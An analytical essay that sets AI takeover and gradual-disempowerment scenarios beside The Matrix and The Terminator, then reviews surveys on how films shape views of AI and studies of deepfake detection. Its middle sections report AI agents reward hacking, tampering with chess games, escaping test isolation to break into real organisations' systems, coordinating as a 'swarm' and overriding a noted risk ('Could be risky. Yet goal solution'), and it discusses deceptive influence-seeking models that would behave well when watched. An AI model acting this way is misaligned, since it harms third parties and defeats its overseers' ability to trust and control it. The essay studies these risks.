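### Power as a means to something else

Most writing on AI catastrophe concerns a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this as a scenario in which misaligned systems act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, perhaps after deceiving the people in charge. They then propose a slower scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slower scenarios, lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Carlsmith and Yampolskiy among the writers who have described a sudden takeover.

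The usual reasoning is instrumental convergence. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) explains how ordinary training might produce a system that seeks influence. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to get more responsibility, just as a bookkeeper who plans to rob a firm will keep accurate accounts for years beforehand. If developers then favour the systems that seem nicest, they reward the appearance of niceness, whether or not it is real.

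Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. One reason to worry is that influence would be useful for many different goals, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it may settle on roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to scheme.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems stay useful until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, and then stop cooperating. That point would most likely come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In a bloodless version, generals give an order and their automated forces ignore it. Christiano warns that "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", much as Yudkowsky did about the capsules. But in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that some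 risk would remain even if almost everything in the scenario were removed. If he is right, showing that one detail is wrong doesn't refute the account.

Christiano is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares about whether everyone would die, and stresses that people could not get rid of the systems afterwards. The timing of the deception also differs from *The Matrix*, where the machines deceive people after winning. Here the systems need to deceive people before they win, and have little reason to continue afterwards.

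### Targets that people can measure

Christiano's essay begins with a different failure, a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that needs no scheming. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which one works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is very good at tasks that have a quick test, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

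A police force, for instance, might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first this mostly means catching burglars. Later the easiest way to improve the figures may be to hide failures and discourage people from complaining. Investors might own more and more on paper, while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is affecting the world.

People would correct some of these targets, as they do now. Christiano thinks the system would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning to correct, so people would need AI to correct it too, and would have to give that AI another measurable target. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he compared the result to delegating work to 100 billion employees. By then nobody could easily reverse the decision to delegate, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an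 AI that didn't want it reversed.

The early part of this is easy to believe, since schools already teach to the test and companies already make their accounts look better than they are. The later part is more doubtful. People have often noticed that a measure was misleading and replaced it, and AI could help them notice sooner. The argument holds only if ways of gaming targets improve faster than ways of checking them. Christiano makes this plausible but doesn't establish it.

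Christiano expects many people in this world to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. Morpheus tells Neo that he has felt the same all his life, but Neo can take a pill and see the pods. Christiano suspects that most people may never agree at any one moment that things have gone badly wrong. For a while, they really would be getting richer.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues, who include David Krueger, think that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. They start with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. You can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because you have earned money yourself. In the United States, pay for labour is equivalent to about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending to about 70%. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and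 officials. Voting and boycotts help make institutions serve people, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the institutions' need for people may matter more.

AI could remove that need in roughly these steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, including the work of making decisions.
2. Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.
3. More income, and more tax, comes from AI, so companies and governments have less reason to look after people.
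4. Attempts to repair one institution put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people come to depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them.
5. People can no longer direct resources or influence events, and may be unable to feed themselves.

In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while the economy grows and increasingly serves other purposes. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Computation might still be cheap, so people who couldn't afford food might still have access to "engaging virtual worlds populated by AI personae". Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, and think the process could end in extinction.

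Gradual loss of control can happen without any AI planning it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as "unintentional" and attributes it to many agents instead of one.

The paper's best evidence is that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway found large amounts of oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. People with loyal AI advisers could also ask them how to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that a company that follows cautious advice loses to one that doesn't. Much therefore depends on whether companies can be cautious and still compete, and on whether governments can agree to limit competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies a further assumption, that technical progress in AI will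 continue without interruption.

### Where the two films fit

| | Do humans survive? | Does anyone deceive them? | Does anything intend their subjection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captivity picture | Yes, in pods | Yes, almost completely | Yes |
| Extermination picture | A few do | No | Skynet mainly intends their deaths |
| Takeover as a means | Perhaps not | Yes, until the takeover | Yes, as a step towards another goal |
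| Measured targets | Yes, at least for a long time | Yes, increasingly | Not necessarily |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps not in the end | Sometimes | No |

*The Terminator* fits a violent takeover, in which everyone can see that something terrible has happened. *The Matrix* is closer to both of the slower accounts, because people go on living under a system they don't control and may not understand. The police force that manufactures a sense of security is a small version of the simulation. A rich but powerless population is also in much the same position as the people in the pods, as James Pryor describes it in his complaint about political freedom.

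The film's machines, however, need human bodies and had to replace a simulation that people rejected, so the prisoners unknowingly have some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, the trouble begins when nobody needs people for anything, and then no one has much reason to keep them fed, let alone to design a world they will accept.

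### Cheating without malice

Researchers can now watch AI systems break rules to complete a task. They call much of this behaviour *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

Two OpenAI models did not need to be hostile to their opponent to try to cheat at chess. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of its 123 runs.

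Those models are old now, but the behaviour has continued. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

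Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can vary widely even within one company. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a worry about what such models would do when more was at stake. Gray Swan classifies the test under loss of control. The deleted file most directly supports the worry about side effects, since the agent did what somebody asked and damaged something the request hadn't mentioned.

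Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 records. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it. The strictest warning reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

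Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests, although it had not prompted any model to cheat. It used another AI to check the test records and treats its figures as lower bounds because that AI may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

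Cheating can also spread among AI agents through exposure alone, without the ringleader a film would probably give them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Among those who saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

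### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. European regulators are assessing the companies' answers and could open formal investigations in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left internet access open. Claude took what it found there to be part of the exercise.

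This is the reverse of Neo's mistake, and it made real targets look harmless. The three models responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026 and it thought the date must be fake. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

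InternetUA, which connected a Mythos 5 incident with both films, told readers that human observers had noticed in time. But Anthropic, describing what seems to be the same episode, said it found that incident and two others by reviewing old records, and that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Fortune (2026) concluded that the models were just completing a task and may not have thought of it as cheating.

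OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month later, makes the agents look less innocent. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to exchange messages, and one wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Unlike the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which doesn't know it is doing harm, this agent had some idea that it was and gave the goal more weight.

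The test encouraged the agents to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had got it. They went on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

Other agents refused to join in, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Another hesitated at first, but stopped hesitating after a fellow agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

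### What behaviour reveals about motive

The incidents are good evidence that an AI can do something dangerous to people without hating them. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also published details that embarrass it and has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review the records. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident.

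Instrumental convergence also has some support. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". They may have picked up the word from stories, but the behaviour matters more, because the takeover account predicts that AIs will gather resources for unspecified later use. Still, the activity grew out of a search for test answers, and wanting access to more computers is very different from wanting to rule people.

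The conditions were also unusual, since both companies had asked their models to attack computer systems and had removed some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. That is reassuring about ordinary use, as long as the safeguards are on.

Low rates of cheating are harder to interpret than high ones. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs may have learned to respect the rules, but if Christiano is right, an influence-seeking model that expected to be watched would also get a low score. Nothing in Gray Swan's results suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is such a model, though the test would become less informative as models got better at recognising tests. Small offences may also lead to larger ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються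 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

The absence of malice in today's systems is not enough to predict what far more capable ones would do. An agent with an afternoon to find a test answer gains little from controlling a power station, but one that has to run a company for ten years might gain a lot, and it would have more time to discover that people could interfere.

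These tests are barely relevant to gradual disempowerment. An AI that never cheated would score a perfect 0% on Gray Swan's test but could still replace a human worker. Kulveit and colleagues propose different measurements, including the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much of what people read and watch still comes mainly from other people.

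## Whether films shape what people and AI models expect of AI

When Eliezer Yudkowsky talked about advanced AI, people often brought up a film, but a representative sample of Americans mentioned science fiction much less often. In a March 2020 survey reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 203, about one in ten, named a film, a programme or a character from one.

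### Which film comes to mind

Some of the answers, with the number of people who gave them, were:

| First thought | People |
|---|---|
| Robots | 554 |
| Computers | 245 |
| AI taking over or ending the world | 56 |
| Amazon's Alexa | 45 |
| *The Terminator* or Skynet | 35 |
| Apple's Siri | 30 |
| *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith | 15 |
| *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* | 12 |
| HAL or *2001* | 10 |
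| *Star Trek* | 5 |

Brewer and colleagues do not list *The Matrix* among the common answers. Their list includes answers with as few as five mentions, so the film probably got five at most. *The Terminator* was by far the most frequently named film, but fewer than 2% of respondents named it, and more named Alexa.

Films may have shaped respondents' ideas of AI more than these numbers suggest. Most respondents typed only a word or two, and somebody who typed "robot" could have been picturing the Terminator or a robot vacuum cleaner. The question also suited *The Terminator* better than *The Matrix*, because Skynet is an AI with a name and an army of robots, while the Matrix is a simulated world. If the survey had asked about simulated worlds, many more people would presumably have mentioned *The Matrix*.

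Respondents who named science fiction, including films, supported AI about as much as everyone else. Those whose first thought was of some danger supported it less than others did, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

People who build AI have different favourites. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) asked AI industry leaders to name the film that portrays the technology most accurately. The top choice was *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Luis Ceze, who ran the AI company OctoML, praised its clear picture of conversational AI. *Her* does not appear among the common answers from 2020, when few people had conversed at length with a computer.

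Journalists' lists are less consistent about *The Matrix*. The Associated Press list of July 2026 appeared in at least two lengths. The eight-film version in the South China Morning Post omits *The Matrix*, and the longer one, ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), adds *WarGames* and a cartoon about a family in a robot apocalypse. An Austrian list from October, *Die 15 besten Science-Fiction-Filme über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Schotzger, 2026), includes *The Matrix*. These lists reflect editors' choices and are weak evidence of what the public remembers.

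### Films in news stories

In the University of Delaware master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) counted references to fictional AI in American news. The thesis used a random sample of 64 stories from 2007 to 2017, taken from three national newspapers and CNN, that had "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Nine of them mentioned a fictional AI. *The Terminator* came up four times and HAL three times.

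*The Matrix* appeared only in passing. One Washington Post article, about software that recommends films, said the software would help readers choose what to watch once they had "cleared The Matrix" from their Netflix queues. The article treated the film as entertainment rather than as a forecast.

Reporters seem to have picked the film that fitted the story. *The Terminator* appeared in articles about autonomous weapons, including one that used the name "The Terminator Conundrum" for a military debate over how much independence to give such weapons. HAL appeared where machines sounded or reasoned like people. If so, *The Matrix* should appear in stories about headsets or faked video, and a search for "artificial intelligence" before 2018 would have missed many of those. Its rarity in this sample is therefore weak evidence that journalists had stopped using it.

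Five of the nine items with a film reference presented AI as a *Pandora's box*, meaning a technology that gets out of control or ends in catastrophe. Only 21 of the full 64 did so, and 43 presented AI as a source of progress. Film references were more common in alarming stories, but the alarm may have come first, since a reporter with an alarming story has a good reason to mention Skynet. Nine items is also a very small number. Obozintsev and a second coder agreed about the Pandora's box label for most of the stories they both checked, but Obozintsev cautions that chance may explain much of that agreement.

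Brewer and colleagues found a similar balance in 114 news stories from 2020, of which 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. But among their survey respondents, 260 gave a Pandora's box answer and 172 a progress answer. Something other than the news seems to have made people gloomier than the coverage, and films are an obvious possible cause.

However, the survey does not support that suspicion. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to answer by naming a danger. They were more likely to name a film, and the odds of doing so rose by about a third with each step up a four-step scale of viewing. Watching science fiction apparently gave people more examples without making them see AI as more threatening.

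### Whether viewers change their minds

Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020. Both times, they asked how much respondents supported developing AI, using public money for AI research, and banning AI altogether. They reversed the scoring of the last answer, then averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4.

Asking the same people twice is a better test of whether science fiction changes attitudes to AI than asking them once. Among people who gave AI the same score in March, science-fiction viewing by itself did not predict any change in attitude by the autumn, in either direction. People who followed technology news nearly every day did become more favourable, by about 0.3 of a point compared with people who seldom followed it.

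Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits:

| Group | Predicted support if they rarely or never watched science fiction | Predicted support if they watched it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely followed technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Followed it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talked about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talked about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science-fiction fans who kept up with the news were the most favourable group in the table, and fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were the least. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news coverage made friendly on-screen robots seem plausible and murderous ones far-fetched. Conversations may have had the opposite effect, because murderous robots are more entertaining to talk about. This is a reasonable guess about the conversations, which nobody recorded.

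The combinations also explain very little. With all three that Brewer and colleagues tested, the model accounted for 49.3% of the variation in people's scores, compared with 48.5% without them.

These results don't show that *The Matrix* had no effect. The survey asked about science fiction in general, so it didn't distinguish fans of *The Matrix* from fans of *Star Trek*, which features a helpful android, Data. The film had also come out 21 years earlier. If it changed someone's view of machines in 1999, their March 2020 score already included that change, and comparing it with their score that autumn can't detect it. Someone who had watched little science fiction since then may not even have counted as a viewer.

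### How people rate The Matrix

In a second survey from the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 people in the United States how realistic and how positive the portrayal of AI was in fifteen films, series and games (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). The table gives the results for five of these titles as percentages and leaves out people who weren't sure.

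| | Realistic | Unrealistic | Positive | Negative | A mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Her* | 54 | 31 | 29 | 14 | 45 |
| *2001* | 44 | 35 | 21 | 19 | 46 |
| *Wall-E* | 42 | 42 | 46 | 9 | 34 |
| *The Terminator* and its sequels | 35 | 49 | 16 | 35 | 40 |
| *The Matrix* | 29 | 51 | 18 | 25 | 44 |

*The Matrix* ranked near the bottom for realism, level with *Men in Black*, a comedy about agents who police aliens. Audiences mostly find *The Matrix* unbelievable, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it as a warning.

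It isn't clear which of the film's many ideas the audience was rejecting, though, because the question covered the portrayal of AI as a whole. A respondent who dismissed the human batteries but still expected machines to take control one day would have ticked "unrealistic", and so would one who found Agent Smith's sneering silly but the simulation quite likely.

The answers on tone are stranger, because only a quarter of respondents called the portrayal negative even though the film's machines breed people for power. Some may have been remembering the third film, in which, as Obozintsev points out, Neo and the machines join forces against Smith. Others may have been saying whether they liked the portrayal.

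### Why a link is not an effect

In the survey by Nader and colleagues, the 560 people who named entertainment as one of their sources of information about AI were no more likely than other respondents to think that AI could take over the world. If films taught people to fear a takeover, this belief should be more common in that group. In the whole sample, 228 people thought AI could take over, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs, a less common subject for blockbusters.

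Nader and colleagues did find links between people's views of AI and whether they thought entertainment media represent it realistically. Of those with an opinion on the media's realism, 455 said yes and 175 said no. Among people who had decided whether they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, 42% of the first group thought they could, compared with 15% of the second. The first group was also more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to think it could replace jobs.

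The result most relevant to *The Matrix* is also the weakest. Of the people who found on-screen AI realistic, 24% thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who didn't. Nader and colleagues report this link as statistically significant, but with groups of this size, a gap that big would turn up about one time in five even if there were no real difference. Their test may have also included people with no opinion on realism, which would explain the discrepancy.

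Even the strong link, between finding screen AI realistic and imagining a relationship with an AI, doesn't show that films cause the belief. Three explanations would produce the same numbers:

1. A man sees *Her*, finds it convincing, and concludes that he could love an AI.
2. A man already feels some affection for the voice in his kitchen speaker, so *Her* strikes him as true to life.
3. Something else produces both. Younger, better-educated men in cities were the likeliest to say that they could form such a bond, and they may also be the likeliest to find screen AI convincing.

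A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Ideally, researchers would compare viewers with people who have never seen a film about AI, but there aren't many such people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several such films.

Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. About 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45% from social media and 42% from television reports. One American respondent wrote, "Does no one watch movies", and added that such stories always end badly.

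People say that films taught them something about AI, but the same films can't have taught everyone the same thing. Of four kinds of feeling about AI, worry was the most common in Australia, Canada and the United States, three of the richer countries surveyed, while excitement was the most common in Brazil, India and Nigeria, even though Hollywood's robots are famous in all six. Local films, news and hopes of getting richer presumably matter too. The online panels in the poorer countries also over-represented city dwellers.

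### What experiments can add

Experiments get round the problem of causation by randomly assigning what participants see. James Bingaman, Brewer and two others published the most relevant one in 2021. As Brewer and colleagues describe it, some participants saw menacing pictures of AI, such as Skynet or Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, while others saw friendly helper robots. Participants also read about AI either as a source of progress or as a Pandora's box. Support for AI was highest among those who saw friendly robots and read about progress, and lowest among those who saw menacing AI and read about danger.

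This finding is evidence that a fictional image can affect opinion when the text beside it supports the same view. It makes Sam Altman's complaint about the press and its one *Terminator* photo look more reasonable. But seeing a photograph of Skynet's robots next to an article is very different from watching a two-hour film, and opinions measured immediately afterwards may not last more than a few days.

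In March 2018, 176 students completed a survey after Obozintsev assigned each of them one of four versions of a newspaper article, without pictures, about software that reads people's emotions. One version described the software's benefits, one its dangers, one both and one neither. The version with both left readers feeling more hopeful and enthusiastic, and Obozintsev found no other effects. Even that result is doubtful, because Obozintsev tested about 36 possible effects, and one or two of those should look significant by chance.

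When asked what AI made them think of, many students wrote about losing control of it, whichever version of the article they had been given. Answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Obozintsev suspects that the students had already got these ideas from films and news stories. That would explain why one article made so little difference, but the thesis can't show where the ideas came from.

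Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 experiments had a clearer result: catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of the danger a little. None of this research tested *The Matrix*. To test it, researchers could show it to half of a group and a different thriller to the other half, and question everybody before, afterwards and some months later. They would need people who hadn't seen the film, most of whom are now young.

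Future studies would also need to measure which questions people ask about AI. These surveys and experiments mostly measured whether people support or fear it. After watching *The Matrix*, a viewer could be as keen on AI research as before but start to wonder who controls what appears on a screen, and none of the scores above would show that change.

### When one viewer matters

An average across viewers can also obscure a film's effect on one powerful person. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* the week it came out in 1983. In the film, a teenager hacks into an American defence computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to ABC News, Reagan asked military leaders how realistic it was. They decided that it wasn't far-fetched at all, and early security measures for government computers followed.

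This is a better example of a useful film than the asteroid blockbusters skluug cites, because this film came before the official concern. Reagan also used it sensibly, treating the plot as a reason to ask people who could find out, rather than as evidence.

In a more recent case, New York's police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020. The machines reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which similar robots hunt people. Nader and colleagues report that members of the City Council mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robots, and that the contract ended in April 2021. The councillors might well have objected anyway and used the episode to help explain why.

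No comparable decision about *The Matrix* has come up in this debate. The film's clearest practical influence is on the builders of virtual reality, who took it as a goal.

### Since ChatGPT

All of the surveys of filmgoers above predate ChatGPT. In 2019, only 13% of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they had learned about AI from using products that contained it. People who had never knowingly used AI had to get their idea of it elsewhere, and films were one possible source. Chatbot users can now draw on their own experience. When Brewer and colleagues asked their question in 2020, "Alexa" was a slightly more common answer than "Terminator". If they asked it again now, "ChatGPT" would probably lead "Terminator" by a wide margin.

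Newer research on how people talk about AI doesn't centre on films. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three main arguments: whether AI comes from careful design or emerges from sheer computing power, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

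*The Matrix* is relevant to the second argument, since Agent Smith is plainly more than a tool, but it offers almost nothing on the first. It starts too late to help with the third, because the machines have already won. Anthis and colleagues also note that people can apply useful ideas from outside AI to it. Films are one vivid source of such ideas, though no longer the only one for people with a chatbot on their phone.

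### Stories in training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which can include scripts, plot summaries and arguments about hostile machines. A model learns to predict how a text continues. If an AI in a story discovers that its operators plan to switch it off, it is likely to resist in what comes next. The worry is that a model that has learned this pattern, and has also learned that it is an AI, might follow the pattern when it is running somebody's software rather than writing a story.

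Behaviour alone can't show whether this has happened. OpenAI's agents may have got the word "swarm" from stories, but programmers also use it for any group of cooperating programs. To find out, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their data included such stories, then compare what they do.

Isolating the effect of *The Matrix* would be harder. Removing the script from the training data would not be enough, because the plot also appears in reviews, philosophy papers and 25 years of articles about AI, including those that call the film a poor guide to the subject.

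## Whether AI companions and synthetic media resemble the film's captivity

Nearly everyone in the simulation in *The Matrix* is unaware that it is a simulation, didn't choose to enter it, and can't leave without outside help. People who compare AI with the film often have only one of these conditions in mind. A deepfake may fool a viewer who is free to switch it off, and a woman who pays for a chatbot boyfriend knows that it is software.

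### Whether people can tell

In most experiments on detecting AI-made media, participants see or hear a series of items, about half of them AI-made, and say which are which, so guessing should get about 50% right. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, gave 87 people 36 clips.

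Pavão deliberately chose difficult still images (*We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 2025), while Kim and Kim used pictures of faces (*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 2026). Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to copy the voices of 220 people (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025). Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues played listeners pairs of songs, one by a human and one by AI (*Echoes of Humanity*, 2025).

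| Material | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday video clips (Xue and colleagues) | 973 | 62.5% |
| Video clips made in several ways (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 87 | 60% |
| Difficult pictures (Pavão) | 165 | 54% |
| Portraits (Kim and Kim) | 1,664 | 85% |
| Voices (Barrington and colleagues) | 300 | 61% for clones, 67% for real voices |
| Songs in random pairs (Figueiredo and colleagues) | 308 | 53% |
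| Songs in similar pairs (Figueiredo and colleagues) | 308 | 66% |

Most of these scores are only slightly better than guessing. The average participant got about six out of ten video clips right, compared with about five for someone guessing. Clips that an AI had made from a written description alone were even harder to spot. Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues recognised just 43% of them, although the test included only six such clips.

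The music results are weaker than they look, because the percentages count only the answers that picked out one song as AI-made. In the other 43% of answers, listeners said that both songs were AI-made, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell, all of which were wrong in this test. Only about a third of all answers were right.

The portraits are the main exception. Kim and Kim's pool held two AI faces for every real one, so calling every face AI would have scored about 67% if the trials matched the pool. Even so, 85% is a good score. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year among people on phones, a gap of about 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

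Those portraits came from image generators available in July 2025, and newer images may be harder to recognise as AI-made. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that American adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Results also depend on the subject of the image and on who picked the examples, so no single percentage describes how well people recognise AI-made images.

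People are only slightly better at telling generated videos from real ones when the subject is serious. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of about 17,850 videos. They were right 60.3% of the time on generated clips and 71.9% of the time on real ones.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies of text, images and voices and concludes that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI-made media. Of the 34 estimates Ramos took from these studies, only eight were clearly better than chance. But several of the studies had fewer than ten judges, and a study that small is unlikely to show that people beat chance even if they do. In all three voice studies, people did better than chance.

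### Knowing that fakes exist

Participants in these experiments usually know that some of what they see is fake, because the researchers have asked them to find it. The people in the film's pods have no such warning. Ramos describes a very small study that suggests a warning might make a large difference. Its participants, 21 women, chatted with a partner who was sometimes a person and sometimes a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

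Barrington and colleagues also asked 304 people whether two recordings were of the same speaker, without telling them that any voice might be artificial. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. A father who gets a call asking for money in his daughter's voice is in a similar position, since he is listening to what she says and has no reason to wonder whether it is her.

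But he can still hang up and ring her. The film's captives have nobody outside the simulation to ring, because everyone they know is in it too. People can also pool what they notice. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where members examine suspicious pictures and videos together. It points out that most experiments test people alone on a fixed set of items, which poorly reflects what happens when thousands of strangers examine a doubtful video.

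People also seem to have a fair idea of their own limits. Before they began, Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 62% of the clips right, and on average they did almost exactly that well. But some were far too confident or too modest, and participants tended to think they were better at the task than other people. Those whose confidence exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share the clips. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who pass on fakes may be the least inclined to check them.

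Most people in the Matrix have no doubt about a world that doesn't exist. A viewer who expects to be wrong about four clips in ten is uncertain, and somebody who has seen too many fakes may stop believing in things that are real. When Sarfraz and colleagues showed people genuine footage of natural scenery, viewers called it real only 48% of the time. Researchers call one version of this problem the *liar's dividend*, in which a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake because people know that recordings can be faked.

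Harari, Harris and Raskin argue that AI could lower a curtain of illusions that people might never notice. The experiments support the claim that particular items can fool people. They give much less support to the claim that people might never notice, since those who wrongly suspect that a real waterfall is fake are plainly aware that they might be deceived.

### Half the uploads and few of the listeners

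A large supply of synthetic media doesn't necessarily reach many people. The music streaming service Deezer announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026. These tracks made up more than half of all new music delivered to Deezer on peak days, but only 1–3% of streams.

Even that figure probably exaggerates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had manipulated the count, usually to collect royalties. If the same share still applied, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. This fits an Econlib reader's remark that attention is scarcer than text.

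Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so its figures don't show what would happen on a service that promoted AI music. It also plans, before the end of 2026, to let users exclude AI music from their searches. Deezer has little in common with the machines in the film, because it offers users a way to avoid the synthetic media on its own service.

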